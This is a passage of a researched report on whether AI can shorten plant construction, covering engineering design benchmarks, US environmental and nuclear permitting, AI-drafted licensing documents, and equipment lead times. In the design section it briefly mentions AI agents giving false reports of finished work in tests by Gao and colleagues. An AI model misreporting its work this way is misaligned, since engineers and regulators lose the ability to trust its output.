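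The agents also needed very clear instructions. Working from the engineers' original requests, they averaged 27 points and succeeded 5% of the time. With a structured request that defined the inputs, outputs and scoring, they averaged 75 points and succeeded 76% of the time. Writing such a request took a median of 65 minutes. Added to the 9 minutes, that makes 74 minutes, which is a speedup of about 6.5 times for the shortest job and 130 times for the longest, not counting the time needed to check the result.

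Those speedups will be hard to repeat in plant design. The engineers wrote their requests after finishing the job, when they had all the data and knew what a good answer looked like. Five of the eight tasks concern the operation of buildings, and none involves laying out a plant. Still, the gain on real technical work is large, even if an engineer spends a whole day checking work that used to take three weeks to produce.

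### Hardware that software designed

A few companies have built what their software designed instead of only simulating it. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron. Its engineers encoded physics, design rules and the limits of manufacturing machines in the program, which turns a specification into a shape ready to make. Noyron is a different kind of AI from the language models in the tests, and some engineers would call it automation rather than AI.

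In June 2024, LEAP 71 fired its first such engine, which burns kerosene and liquid oxygen and produces 5 kilonewtons of thrust. AEL, which owns the test site, confirms the long burn in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024). The University of Sheffield, which helped with the test, says that the engine worked the first time and that the design took less than two weeks from final specification to manufacturing. LEAP 71's managing director, Josefine Lissner, says designing it the traditional way would take many months or even years.

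LEAP 71 has since tested two engines with four times the thrust. 3D Printing Industry reported that the engines went from initial specification to ignition, including manufacturing, in under three weeks. The company also worked with the German research organisation Fraunhofer on an unusually shaped copper engine, printed as a single piece, which fired successfully on the first attempt.

Software from the electronics company Quilter laid out the two circuit boards of a working computer with 843 components. Professional designers quoted 428 hours for the job. The software ran for 27 hours and an engineer spent another 38.5 hours cleaning up the result, according to PCD&F, a trade magazine for circuit-board designers. The engineer's time was about one-eleventh of the quoted hours. The whole job was about 6.5 times faster than the quote if the software's hours are included and none of the work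 overlapped. The computer started up at the first attempt, whereas designers typically allow for three to five further versions.

The 428 hours are a quoted estimate, and nobody timed a designer doing the same boards. Quilter's software also did only part of the design. It started with a finished circuit diagram and produced a layout ready for manufacture, according to Nijhawan (2026). VentureBeat reported that the boards follow an existing reference platform from the chip maker NXP. Still, laying out a board resembles routing pipes through a plant, so the result is some evidence that AI could speed up pipe routing.

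Both companies started from a settled specification and made something small enough to test in a day. An engine printed in one piece doesn't need a soil survey or drawings from thirty suppliers, and if it fails, the company can print another. A fab with 100,000 tool connections needs both, and it can't be replaced so easily if it fails.

### How far the design phase could shrink

Missing information limits how much AI can speed up design. Engineers need to know how much weight the ground can bear, where the old pipes run and how large the chosen compressor will be. Surveyors have to drill to test the ground, and suppliers may not give final dimensions until they have an order. AI can work from estimates in the meantime, but engineers may have to redo work once the real figures arrive. A new chemical process may also need a pilot plant to check the simulation, and faster computing doesn't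 shorten the time a catalyst takes to age.

Old projects could supply some of the missing knowledge, but McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the AEC industry* describes most firms' archives as unusable because the records are inconsistent, on paper or scattered across systems. Most of the records also give decisions without the reasons for them.

Work can stall when clients change the design or mistakes come to light on site. McKinsey imagines a site supervisor who finds that prefabricated pipes no longer fit because of a late design change. Today the supervisor might spend days on requests for information, drawing reviews and cost estimates while crews wait. In McKinsey's scenario, AI agents compare a photo with the 3D model and the purchase records and draft new pipe routes within minutes, and the responsible engineers choose one within hours. The scenario is hypothetical, but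 AI should be good at shortening this kind of delay. If changes become cheaper, clients may also make more of them.

An engineer's legal responsibility is harder to automate, because someone has to be legally responsible if a pressure vessel bursts. McKinsey expects owners to leave work with serious risks to firms that can take on the liability. Insurers and contracts may also require records of what the AI did and who approved it. If an engineer must personally understand every drawing before signing it, the design phase can go no faster than engineers can read. Firms could instead let engineers approve a method of checking, then review only samples and exceptions. That would save far more time, but only if the checks catch false reports like those in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

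There is good reason to expect such checks. Gao and colleagues had software that could tell right answers from wrong ones in all six of their fields, and they tested it on deliberately flawed designs. An engineering firm could have its AI agents run similar checks before reporting a job as finished. However, experts had to define the acceptance criteria for each task. Firms can spread that work over many projects if they reuse the same designs. Reuse also makes Noyron fast, because once the rules for an engine are in the program, a new specification needs little new engineering.

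AI may also find better designs by trying more of them. In 11 attempts at one task set by Jiang and colleagues, AI found a cold-weather behavior of a heat pump that the engineer's method had missed, and scored higher than the engineer. When given the engineer's own instructions, it followed them step by step in 15 of 18 attempts and only matched the engineer's score in those.

Low scores from 2026 are weak evidence that AI will stay bad at design and engineering work. Jiang and colleagues point out that the leading models' reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from under 10% in early 2025 to over 60% by November 2026. Trouble transferring files between programs seems easier to fix than a lack of engineering knowledge, since the models often reached the same targets when they could choose their own tools. Better models will not shorten the wait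 for a soil survey in the same way.

The invented plant from the previous section shows how much waiting matters. Suppose that two of its six months of design are spent waiting for surveys, suppliers, decisions and signatures, and that AI makes the other four months of work ten times faster. Design then takes 2.4 months, a speedup of 2.5, and the plant is ready 3.6 months sooner. Making the work a hundred times faster would save only about 11 more days, while halving the waiting would save another month. An owner who repeats a standard design with the same suppliers might manage that, since most of the equipment data would be on file before the project began.

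## Permitting and licensing

Once engineers have fixed a plant's layout and main equipment, the owner can apply for permission to build it. The owner's staff and consultants prepare documents that describe the plant and its effects. These applications also let the public know that someone plans to build. Officials review the documents and send back questions, often in several rounds, and on larger projects the public can comment on a draft. The officials then decide, and opponents may challenge the decision in court. AI that writes documents speeds up the preparation of applications, but it does little to shorten the wait for a court ruling.

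### How long US reviews take

In the US, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they fund it, permit it or let it use federal land. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Manitius, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of review. For types of action that don't normally have significant effects, an agency can apply a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. If it expects no significant effects, or doesn't know, it writes an environmental assessment, for which the law allows one year. If it expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement, which is the slowest of the three. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, found that energy-related federal actions overwhelmingly use exclusions (CATF, 2026).

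*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, reports that impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 26 months from the official notice that starts the process to the final statement, down from 43 months in 2019. Only 41% took two years or less, which has been the legal deadline since 2023. Of the 1,903 statements finished since 2010, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. After the final statement, agencies took a median of another 2.8 months to reach a decision, although the rules made them wait only 30 days.

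The 26 months include time when an agency, an applicant or Congress held a project up, because agencies didn't consistently record these pauses. CEQ started counting at the notice and stopped before any lawsuit, so the figure leaves out the applicant's early preparation and time in court.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 18 months for reviews of new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* compares planned and actual times for recent reviews.

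| Review | What the figure counts | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Whole review | Days or weeks | Manitius and colleagues |
| Environmental assessments by the Department of Transportation | Whole review, if begun and finished in 2021 to 2023 | 9.6 months on average | CEQ |
| Environmental impact statement | Notice to final statement, 2024 | 26 months (median) | CEQ |
| NuScale's US460 reactor design | Safety review | 22 months (24 planned) | NRC |
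| Construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor | Safety review | 18 months (27 planned) | NRC |
| Construction permit for Kairos's Hermes 2 test reactors | Safety review | 10 months (14 planned) | NRC |

A construction permit lets a company build a reactor but not run it, so TerraPower needs a further licence before it can start up.

Permitting is fairly easy for the hypothetical plant from the earlier sections and takes six months. If the plant needed an impact statement that took the median time, the project would take 68 months instead of 48. Permitting would then be the only critical path, and each of the first 20 months cut from it would shorten the project by a month. After that, the equipment order would delay the plant just as much, so faster permitting alone would save no more time.

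### Two experiments with documents

Two experiments published in early 2026 tested AI on permit documents and arrived at very different savings.

In March, the US Department of Energy (2026) reported that a tool from the company Everstar had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team typically needs four to six weeks, so the tool was 20 to 30 times faster, counted in working days.

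According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool wrote only one chapter of a licence application, working from safety analyses that experts had already written for the department's own approval process. Experts had also written detailed instructions for each step, including which requirements each section had to meet. The reactor was a generic design with no real applicant. The expert who reviewed the chapter thought it was about what one would expect of a "Revision 0", or first draft. The tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range, which is a serious thing to confuse in a reactor. But it also listed the information missing from its sources, which might save a real applicant a round of questions.

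The other experiment, *DraftNEPABench*, tested AI agents on drafting sections of environmental impact statements. Acharya, Lakha and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) ran it with a researcher from OpenAI. Nineteen experts turned parts of 22 published statements into 102 tasks. For each task, an agent had to write a section using instructions and an average of six references. The published sections averaged 1,266 words.

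The three agents wrote clearly but made too many mistakes. AI judges gave them 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5 for clarity but only 2.6 to 3.5 for accuracy. The agents used AI models from 2025 and averaged 8 to 14 minutes per draft. The experts checked drafts for 25 of the tasks and also liked Anthropic's Claude Code best, rating several of its drafts as good as the published text or better. Some drafts by OpenAI's Codex CLI would have taken more work to revise than to write without AI.

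OpenAI (2026) reports that experts estimated the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. The estimate is the experts' judgement and does not come from timing people at work with and without the agents.

Everstar's 20-fold speedup and Codex CLI's 15% saving differ mostly because they count different things. If five hours is 15% of the work, an expert takes about 33 hours to draft a subsection. Codex CLI produced its drafts in under 8 minutes, so counting only the time to generate the text, as the Department of Energy did, would give a speedup of about 260. The experts' estimate is much lower because people still have to check the facts, correct the citations and rewrite whatever is wrong. The Everstar figure leaves out this kind of work and the time experts spent writing the tool's instructions.

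The tasks also differ, since Everstar's tool mainly converted a preliminary safety analysis into another agency's format, while the benchmark's agents had to combine facts from several reports. The benchmark's models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably leave fewer errors to fix. So 15% is likely too low for the end of 2026. Finding out by how much would take a timed comparison in which two teams start from the same information and work until the regulator accepts the document.

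Drafting also takes up only part of the review. Even if it filled half of the 26 months that a typical impact statement takes, cutting drafting time by 15% would shorten the review by only about two months. OpenAI expects average approval times for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall from months to weeks, but faster drafting alone can't achieve that for projects that need an impact statement. The Department of Energy cites a study in which its National Reactor Innovation Center found potential to cut both document writing and the regulator's review cycles by up to 50%. A cut of that size would matter more in the review cycles than in writing, because reviewers' questions can delay an application for months after it is written.

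### AI agents between applicant and regulator

When NRC reviewers need to know more, they send the applicant a formal request for additional information. One cycle of question and answer usually takes 60 to 90 days, because managers have to approve the question and the applicant has to prepare a formal reply. Reviewers asked more than 4,000 such questions about the first NuScale design.

In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) think most of the cost and delay arise in this exchange. The team, from Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories, used a language model to sort 1,236 documents from NRC reviews of advanced reactors. Replies to formal questions made up 69% of them. In 95% of the documents, the model found no blocking issue, such as a wait for NRC guidance or a supplier's data.

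That 95% is easy to misread because a question with no blocking issue can still be hard to answer. In the team's model, 57% of questions are complex and take about 120 hours of work each. Counting documents may also miss some waiting, because an applicant usually files a reply only after it has done the analysis.

One proposal would give the regulator and the applicant an AI agent each. The agents would settle routine questions directly and record every message in a shared log, but a named person would have to sign anything legally binding. In a mock review of fault-detection software, the agents completed two rounds of questions in under two minutes. In a second test, the regulator's agent requested validation results, and the applicant's agent replied that the formal test reports were not finished. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal question for a person to approve. The agents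 could find the gap in minutes, but engineers would still have had to complete the reports.

The team then modelled a full review with 4,000 questions. The conventional process takes 42 months. The review takes 21 months if each side uses its own AI tools but keeps the formal exchange, and 15 months, about 65% less than the conventional process, if their AI agents communicate with each other. In both AI cases, the most novel questions determine how long the review takes, because they need the most careful human review and the most rounds of follow-up.

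Six of the 15 months are a fixed allowance for work before the application. The model's inputs break down the remaining time, about 266 days.

| What takes the time in the modelled review | Days |
|---|---|
| People checking what the agents drafted | 126 |
| Physics simulations | 105 |
| Passing messages between the two organisations | 35 |

People would spend nearly half of the remaining review time reading. Passing messages would take 210 days with separate AI tools and 35 days with the agents, which explains the whole six-month difference between the two AI cases. This assumes that each exchange would take 30 days through the formal process and 5 days through the agents. Argonne National Laboratory's *Modernizing nuclear licensing to expedite advanced reactor deployment* describes the system as something that could help reviewers in the future.

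*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides for an industry visit in May 2026, compares the 15 months and $28 million with 7 years and $500 million for NuScale. Going from 7 years to 15 months would be a cut of 82%, but the slides give 65%, which matches the paper's 42-month baseline. The $500 million is what NuScale spent on its whole application, while the $28 million covers only the handling of 4,000 questions, for which the paper's estimate without AI is $89 million. The 7 years probably include NuScale's preparation before the review began, so it is fairer to compare the 15 months with 42.

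The 42-month starting point is out of date. The NRC has since reviewed a second NuScale design, the US460, in 22 months. The model predicts almost exactly that duration for a review with separate AI tools, but the NRC had barely started using AI at the time. The review was faster partly because the second design built on the first. Still, an agency that can already finish in 22 months has less to gain from AI than the 65% implies.

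### Why TerraPower's review was quick

TerraPower plans to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its safety review in 18 months instead of 27 and spent 11% less than it had estimated. In June 2026, Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

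AI is unlikely to explain much of the nine months, given the dates. The NRC had finished TerraPower's review by mid-December 2025, so the review must have started by about June 2024. The NRC delivered its first internal AI tool in 2025 and planned to expand AI into licensing in 2026. In December 2025, it still listed AI as work in progress. Staff were piloting a tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant and using a chatbot to find precedents and compare documents.

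Executive Order 14300 also came late in TerraPower's review, which was at least eleven months old by May 2025, so the order could only have sped up the rest of it. Congress had already directed the NRC to license reactors more efficiently in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The agency's managers made their own changes, giving reviews to core teams, merging some review phases, having staff draft safety evaluations early and limiting an advisory committee to novel issues. For Hermes 2, reviewers reused environmental information from Hermes 1, a similar reactor, and finished four months early at 43% below the estimated cost. The NRC issued both Hermes permits before 2025.

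By October 2025, the NRC was reducing review times without making its evaluations less thorough, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025). Dave and colleagues cite NRC figures that process changes without AI cut schedules by 40% and staff hours by 35% in routine licensing of operating reactors. These reductions are larger than any measured from AI in permitting.

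People tend to credit the measure they worked on. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to examine NRC's proposed FY 2027 budget* (2026) credits the ADVANCE Act with faster licensing, including the fastest ever second renewal of a reactor licence. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) mentions both the ADVANCE Act and the executive orders.

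The 27 months may also be a poor measure of how long the review would otherwise have taken. All six finished reviews that the NRC lists ended one to nine months early, which suggests that it planned cautiously. Sall's statement is more plausible for reviews that ran in 2026, when staff had more AI tools. To measure the tools' effect, the NRC would have to compare reviews of similar applications done with and without them.

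### Waiting that only a government can shorten

Some of the wait for a permit doesn't depend on how fast anyone works. If the law gives the public 45 days to comment, the 45 days have to pass. An ecologist who must count breeding birds has to wait for the breeding season, and may have to come back the next year to see whether the first count was typical. AI can identify bird calls in recordings and might show from older surveys that a new one is unnecessary, but it can't supply a season of data that nobody collected. Courts have to hear both sides and leave time for appeals. When a minister or a county board hesitates because voters are angry, a better-written application may not change anything.

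A government can shorten several of these waits by changing the rules. The 30-day wait after a final impact statement came from CEQ's regulations. CEQ finalized their repeal in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026), though individual agencies can keep similar waits in their own procedures. Moving a type of project from impact statements to categorical exclusions saves even more time, cutting a review from about two years to days or weeks.

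The Trump administration has changed or proposed to change many other rules:

- The Environmental Protection Agency proposed hard deadlines for its NEPA reviews, according to E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*. The proposal also reflects a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that limited NEPA's reach.
- The NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, as Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported.
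- Reactor companies can now reuse data from the Departments of Energy and Defense in their applications, under a rule covered by Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Some lawmakers had raised concerns about it.

Changing the rules also takes time. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The changes include narrower environmental reviews and a revised rule on radiation protection. Opponents can challenge new rules in court, and a later government can reverse them while a project is still under way. Deadlines may not save time either, since an agency can meet them by asking applicants to do more before the review period starts.

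Waiving a review also doesn't remove the reason for it. Engineers still need to know whether the ground will bear a reactor, even if no official asks, and neighbours who lose their chance to comment may sue instead. Even so, a government that badly wanted a particular plant could probably shorten permitting more with a new law than any software could, but how far it would go depends on politics.

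### More filings and more objections

If applications cost less to write, companies may submit more of them, including for projects they are not sure they want to build. Reviewers would then have more to read, which could slow reviews. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, says the NRC already expects a large increase in applications for advanced reactors and calls on the agency to better assess its staffing needs. Hiring is slow, with NRC posts taking an average of 148 days to fill in 2023, according to Dave and colleagues.

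A queue for human review could quickly use up the savings. In the model, reviewers can check three of the most novel questions a day, so 252 questions take 84 days. If the same reviewers also had to handle a second application of the same size, the queue would last 168 days and the process would take nearly 18 months instead of 15. That delay would cancel about half the time that the agents saved over separate AI tools.

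Opponents can use the same technology. A residents' group that once could not afford a consultant could have AI read a 1,000-page impact statement overnight and list its gaps. Some of those gaps will be real, and finding them before construction may prevent an expensive mistake. But agencies have to respond to substantive comments, and a few hundred detailed ones take much longer to answer than a petition. AI-written applications may also contain more errors for opponents to find. OpenAI warns that models may not detect that their sources are outdated or inconsistent unless told to check, and the resulting errors could give opponents grounds to sue.

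PNNL is building tools that could increase the flow of documents both to and from agencies. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes software that lets agency staff search more than 140,000 environmental documents in plain language. It also describes plans to help companies and the public prepare their own submissions faster. Another PNNL tool, CommentNEPA, helps agencies sort the comments they receive. Sorting should help with the many comments that repeat one another, but officials will still have to work through those that raise new points.

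## Procurement and the making of equipment

A permit lets crews start work on a site, but some of the machines they need to install take longer to deliver than the building takes to put up.

The wait for a machine has four parts. First, the buyer's engineers write a specification, makers bid, and the buyer and the chosen maker agree on a contract. The order then waits until the maker has a free slot in its factory. Next, the maker builds the machine. Finally, it tests the machine and ships it.

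Specifying and bidding are information work, and AI should be able to speed up most of it. Waiting for a production slot involves no work for AI to speed up. Manufacture includes some information work, because makers design many large machines partly to order, but most of it is physical. Testing and transport are also physical, apart from the paperwork for customs and heavy loads. Published lead times for equipment usually start when the buyer places the order, so they leave out specifying and bidding, which AI could shorten most.

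### Lead times in 2026

Large gas turbines, which drive the generators in gas-fired power stations, have the longest wait. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, says they take more than five years from order to delivery. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* puts the wait at six years. The makers report similar waits. In July 2026, the US maker GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 deliveries (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In the same month, S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) quoted an executive of Mitsubishi Power, a Japanese maker, who gave delivery times of five years.

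Estimates for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, vary more. A mid-2025 survey by Wood Mackenzie, cited by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the wait for the biggest transformers at three to five years, and analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) put it at up to four years for high-capacity units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 months for the largest. The estimates may not conflict, because Rystad's figures are minimums and cover the world market, while most of the others are for the US.

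The Next Web reports that some suppliers of switchgear, the equipment that routes power and cuts off faulty circuits, are almost sold out through 2028.

Chip factories wait less for their machines. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. This includes the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Demand for AI chips has grown since, so the wait may now be longer.

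| Equipment | Time from order to delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | More than 5 years, or about 6 | Noble; Wood Mackenzie |
| Small gas turbines | 18 to 36 months | Noble |
| US power transformers, average | 128 weeks (about 2.5 years) | Power Magazine, from Wood Mackenzie |
| Largest transformers | More than 2 years; 3 to 5 years | Rystad Energy; The Next Web |
| Switchgear | After 2028 at some suppliers | The Next Web |
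| Fab equipment, including lithography | 12 to 18 months (2025 estimate) | Epoch AI |

The main equipment for the hypothetical plant in the earlier sections takes 30 months to arrive. If the plant needed a large gas turbine with a five-year wait, the project would take 78 months instead of 48, and crews would finish the building two and a half years before the turbine arrived.

### How workers make a large transformer

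A large transformer is a set of copper coils around a steel core in a tank of oil, and it can weigh as much as 450 tonnes. The maker's engineers first calculate the coils, insulation and cooling for the customer's voltage and site. AI could help most at this stage of manufacture, since pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) reports that makers often have to build to a bespoke design and that training new engineers takes time.

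To build a transformer's core, workers cut magnetic steel into thin sheets and stack thousands of them. Other workers wind the coils, guiding insulated copper around a cylinder turn by turn and placing spacers so that oil can flow between the turns. Winding a large coil can take weeks. With more winding machines and trained winders, a factory can make several coils at once, but two teams can't wind the same coil. Crews then lower the finished coils onto the core, close the core at the top and connect the leads.

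Paper and pressboard insulation absorbs water from the air, which would weaken it, so crews next bake the whole assembly in a vacuum oven for days to dry it. More heat would speed up the drying but would also damage the paper. The crews then put the assembly in its tank, fill the tank with oil under vacuum, and let it stand while the oil soaks in.

Engineers test the finished transformer with voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. They also check the cooling by running the transformer until the oil temperature levels off, which takes many hours because the machine is so heavy. If the insulation fails, crews have to open the tank, repair the fault and dry the assembly again.

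Before transport, crews usually drain the transformer's oil and remove its outer parts. A special rail wagon, trailer or ship carries the rest to the site, where other crews reassemble the transformer, refill it and test it again.

Drying, soaking and the heat test set a minimum time of only weeks for any one transformer, so they can't explain a wait of more than two years. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* shows that average lead times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Paper takes no longer to dry than it did in 2021, so the extra 70 weeks must be mostly waiting, either for a factory slot or for materials and parts. Those 70 weeks are 58% of the 2024 lead time. The share spent waiting is probably higher, because part of the 2021 lead time was also waiting.

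One slow step in making a gas turbine is casting the first blades behind the combustion chamber. These blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and survive because of internal cooling, coatings and the way they are cast. To make the strongest blades, a foundry pours molten alloy into a mould and draws the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the whole blade solidifies as a single crystal. If the mould comes out too fast, stray crystals form and the blade has to be scrapped. Wood Mackenzie calls this casting the industry's critical bottleneck, because only a handful of suppliers can do it at scale.

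### The queue

Dividing a maker's backlog by its yearly output gives a rough estimate of a new customer's wait. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines under contract in mid-2026 and expected to reach 20 GW of yearly output in the third quarter.

116 GW ÷ 20 GW per year = 5.8 years

GE Vernova also plans to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises in steps on those dates, the last of the 116 GW will ship in about spring 2031, a year sooner than if output stayed at 20 GW. This is consistent with the company taking reservations for 2031.

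The estimate depends on GE Vernova meeting its targets and customers keeping their orders and reservations. The company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, and at that pace the backlog would last nearly ten years, although one quarter may not be typical. Of the 116 GW, only 53 GW are firm orders and the other 63 GW are slot reservations. If all the reservations were cancelled, the queue would shrink to less than three years at the target rate.

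If AI cuts the time one buyer spends on specifying and bidding from six months to two weeks, that buyer joins the queue five and a half months earlier and gets its turbine at least that much sooner, while the customers it overtakes wait slightly longer. If every buyer does the same, all the orders arrive five and a half months earlier but in the same sequence, so the factory ships the same turbines to the same customers on the same dates as before.

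Meanwhile the queue is growing. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova signed 20 GW of orders and reservations in the second quarter, as much as it plans to build in a year, and that backlogs are 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. GE Vernova's total orders, which include much besides turbines, rose 96% to $29.3 billion in the third quarter, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), published in October on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

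Demand for AI has so far added to the waits for grid equipment, whatever time AI saves in procurement. Data centres ordered more than $5 billion of this equipment from GE Vernova in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025.

### Why makers can't expand quickly

Turbine makers can shorten the queue only by producing more, and the quickest way is to get more out of their existing factories. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine plants by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Wood Mackenzie estimates that this expansion costs over $160 million and raises output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80. Siemens Energy now runs key facilities around the clock, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028.

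Wood Mackenzie estimates the world's capacity to make gas turbines at 60 to 70 GW a year. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects manufacturers' plans to raise it by roughly 30% by 2030, which would bring it to between 78 and 91 GW. Buyers ordered more than 100 GW in 2025. If they kept ordering at that rate, the queue would still be growing in 2030. But Wood Mackenzie expects orders to peak in 2026, after which the new capacity could start to catch up.

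A new transformer factory needs its own long-lead equipment. An executive at Hitachi Energy, the largest maker of transformers, told pv magazine that the machines can take two to four years to procure. That is about as long as customers wait for transformers. Even a modest expansion is slow. In February 2024, Hitachi Energy (2024) announced that it would spend just over 30 million euros on expanding its existing transformer factory in Bad Honnef, Germany, and expected to finish in 2026.

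Suppliers of parts have to grow too. Hitachi Energy (2026) agreed in June to buy Canduct, a maker of transformer insulation kits, to ease what it called a critical bottleneck in North America. For turbines, Noble warns that adding new suppliers of castings and heat-resistant coatings too quickly could make blades wear out early.

Makers also hesitate to expand because they remember the last slump. Noble describes how turbine makers were left with too much capacity when the boom of the dot-com years collapsed. Transformer makers had excess capacity until a few years ago, Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, said in Toyo Keizai's *Nobody Saw It Coming* (2026). His company now has a backlog of $47.6 billion and, S&P Global reports, has committed over $9 billion to expansion, including $1.5 billion for transformers. Yet in McDonnell's *Electric grid transformer delays show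 no sign of easing* (2026), Schierenbeck said that "nobody wants to overinvest" and that the delays will last unless buyers change their strategy.

A buyer could remove this reluctance by committing years ahead to buy a factory's output, because the maker would then carry less of the risk. AI can't remove it by making factories quicker to design.

The transformer shortage shows signs of easing. Rystad Energy expects factories with a combined annual capacity of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (a unit of transformer size) to come online in 2026, with the largest share in the US.

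### Where AI could help

No turbine or transformer maker appears to have published a measured case in which AI led to earlier delivery. The arguments for using AI in procurement are therefore based on how it could help.

AI would be most valuable in the equipment makers' factories. If it helped GE Vernova raise turbine output by 10% with its existing machines, from 20 to 22 GW a year, the company would clear its 116 GW queue in about 5.3 years instead of 5.8. The last customer would get its turbine about six months sooner, without delaying anyone else's.

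AI can shorten delivery times only if it helps at the bottleneck. If a shortage of blades is delaying turbines, faster assembly would only leave more half-built turbines waiting for blades. AI might help a foundry produce more good blades without speeding up casting, by predicting which furnace settings cause defects. Suppose a foundry scraps 20% of its blades and AI halves that. It would get 90 good blades from every 100 castings instead of 80, or 12.5% more, from the same furnaces. Turbine makers have spent decades reducing defects, so an easy gain of that size may no longer exist.

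AI could also help buyers agree on standard specifications. Utilities often ask for transformers that differ in small ways, and each difference adds work for the manufacturer's engineers. An AI could compare hundreds of old specifications and show which differences mattered. With a standard design, the manufacturer could skip most of the engineering and build several units in a row, and a buyer could order before its own engineers had finished designing the plant. Someone at each utility would still have to accept a transformer slightly different from the one it last ordered.

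A standard unit is also easier to swap between projects. If one project is cancelled, another can take its transformer if the voltage, size and connections fit. AI could search manufacturers' stock and other owners' surplus for machines that nearly fit, then redesign the foundations, pipes and cables around the best one. Engineers can already do this, but a full redesign takes so long that they would rarely try it for ten candidates. This may be the best use of AI for a single buyer, who would not have to wait for a machine to be made. But the supply of such machines is small, and it would run out sooner if every buyer used AI to look for them.

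Predicting late deliveries, like those McKinsey found at recent fabs, would save less time. An AI that read suppliers' messages, production reports and shipping records might spot a delay months before the supplier admitted it. The equipment would still arrive late, but the owner could move crews to other work or look for a replacement in time.

### Paying to go first, or buying smaller machines

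A rich enough buyer may be able to avoid waiting its turn by offering the maker a higher price, or by paying another customer for its place if the contract allows it. AI companies are well placed to do this. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, or $600 million for a gigawatt. An ordinary power company would find it hard to pay double, because turbines make up 20 to 30% of the cost of an efficient gas plant. Paying double for a gigawatt of turbines would add only 2 to 6% to the cost of a very large data centre, which Epoch AI associates with investments of $10 billion to $30 billion.

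Paying to move to the front of the turbine queue works for one project at a time. SB Energy's planned 9.2-gigawatt gas plant at Portsmouth, which Wood Mackenzie gives as an example of demand driven by data centres, could need 24 to 30 large turbines. That is four to five months of GE Vernova's output at 70 to 80 a year. If the whole order went to the front of the queue, every other customer would wait four to five months longer. A second buyer of that size would have to outbid the first.

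Buyers can also switch to machines with a shorter wait. Small gas turbines take 18 to 36 months to arrive, and many of them are aeroderivatives, which makers adapt from jet engines. GE Vernova sold 61 of these in the second quarter of 2026. Luckow finds that US developers also prefer plants that run gas turbines alone, without the steam turbine that would generate more electricity from the same fuel, because they are quicker to build.

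A determined buyer can greatly shorten a project, as xAI did with its data centre Colossus. It brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power. According to Epoch AI, xAI completed the site in 122 days, where one to two years is more typical. The turbines don't account for all the time saved, but the finished building would have been of little use without early power.

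Smaller equipment such as mobile generators and fuel cells costs more per megawatt and in fuel than large turbines, according to GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik. Utility Dive reported that he expects large turbines to win on economics in the 2030s. His company has an interest in selling large turbines, but it also sells smaller aeroderivative ones, and his claim about fuel is consistent with the physics. A company that expects to earn billions by having an AI model a year earlier may still accept the higher costs.

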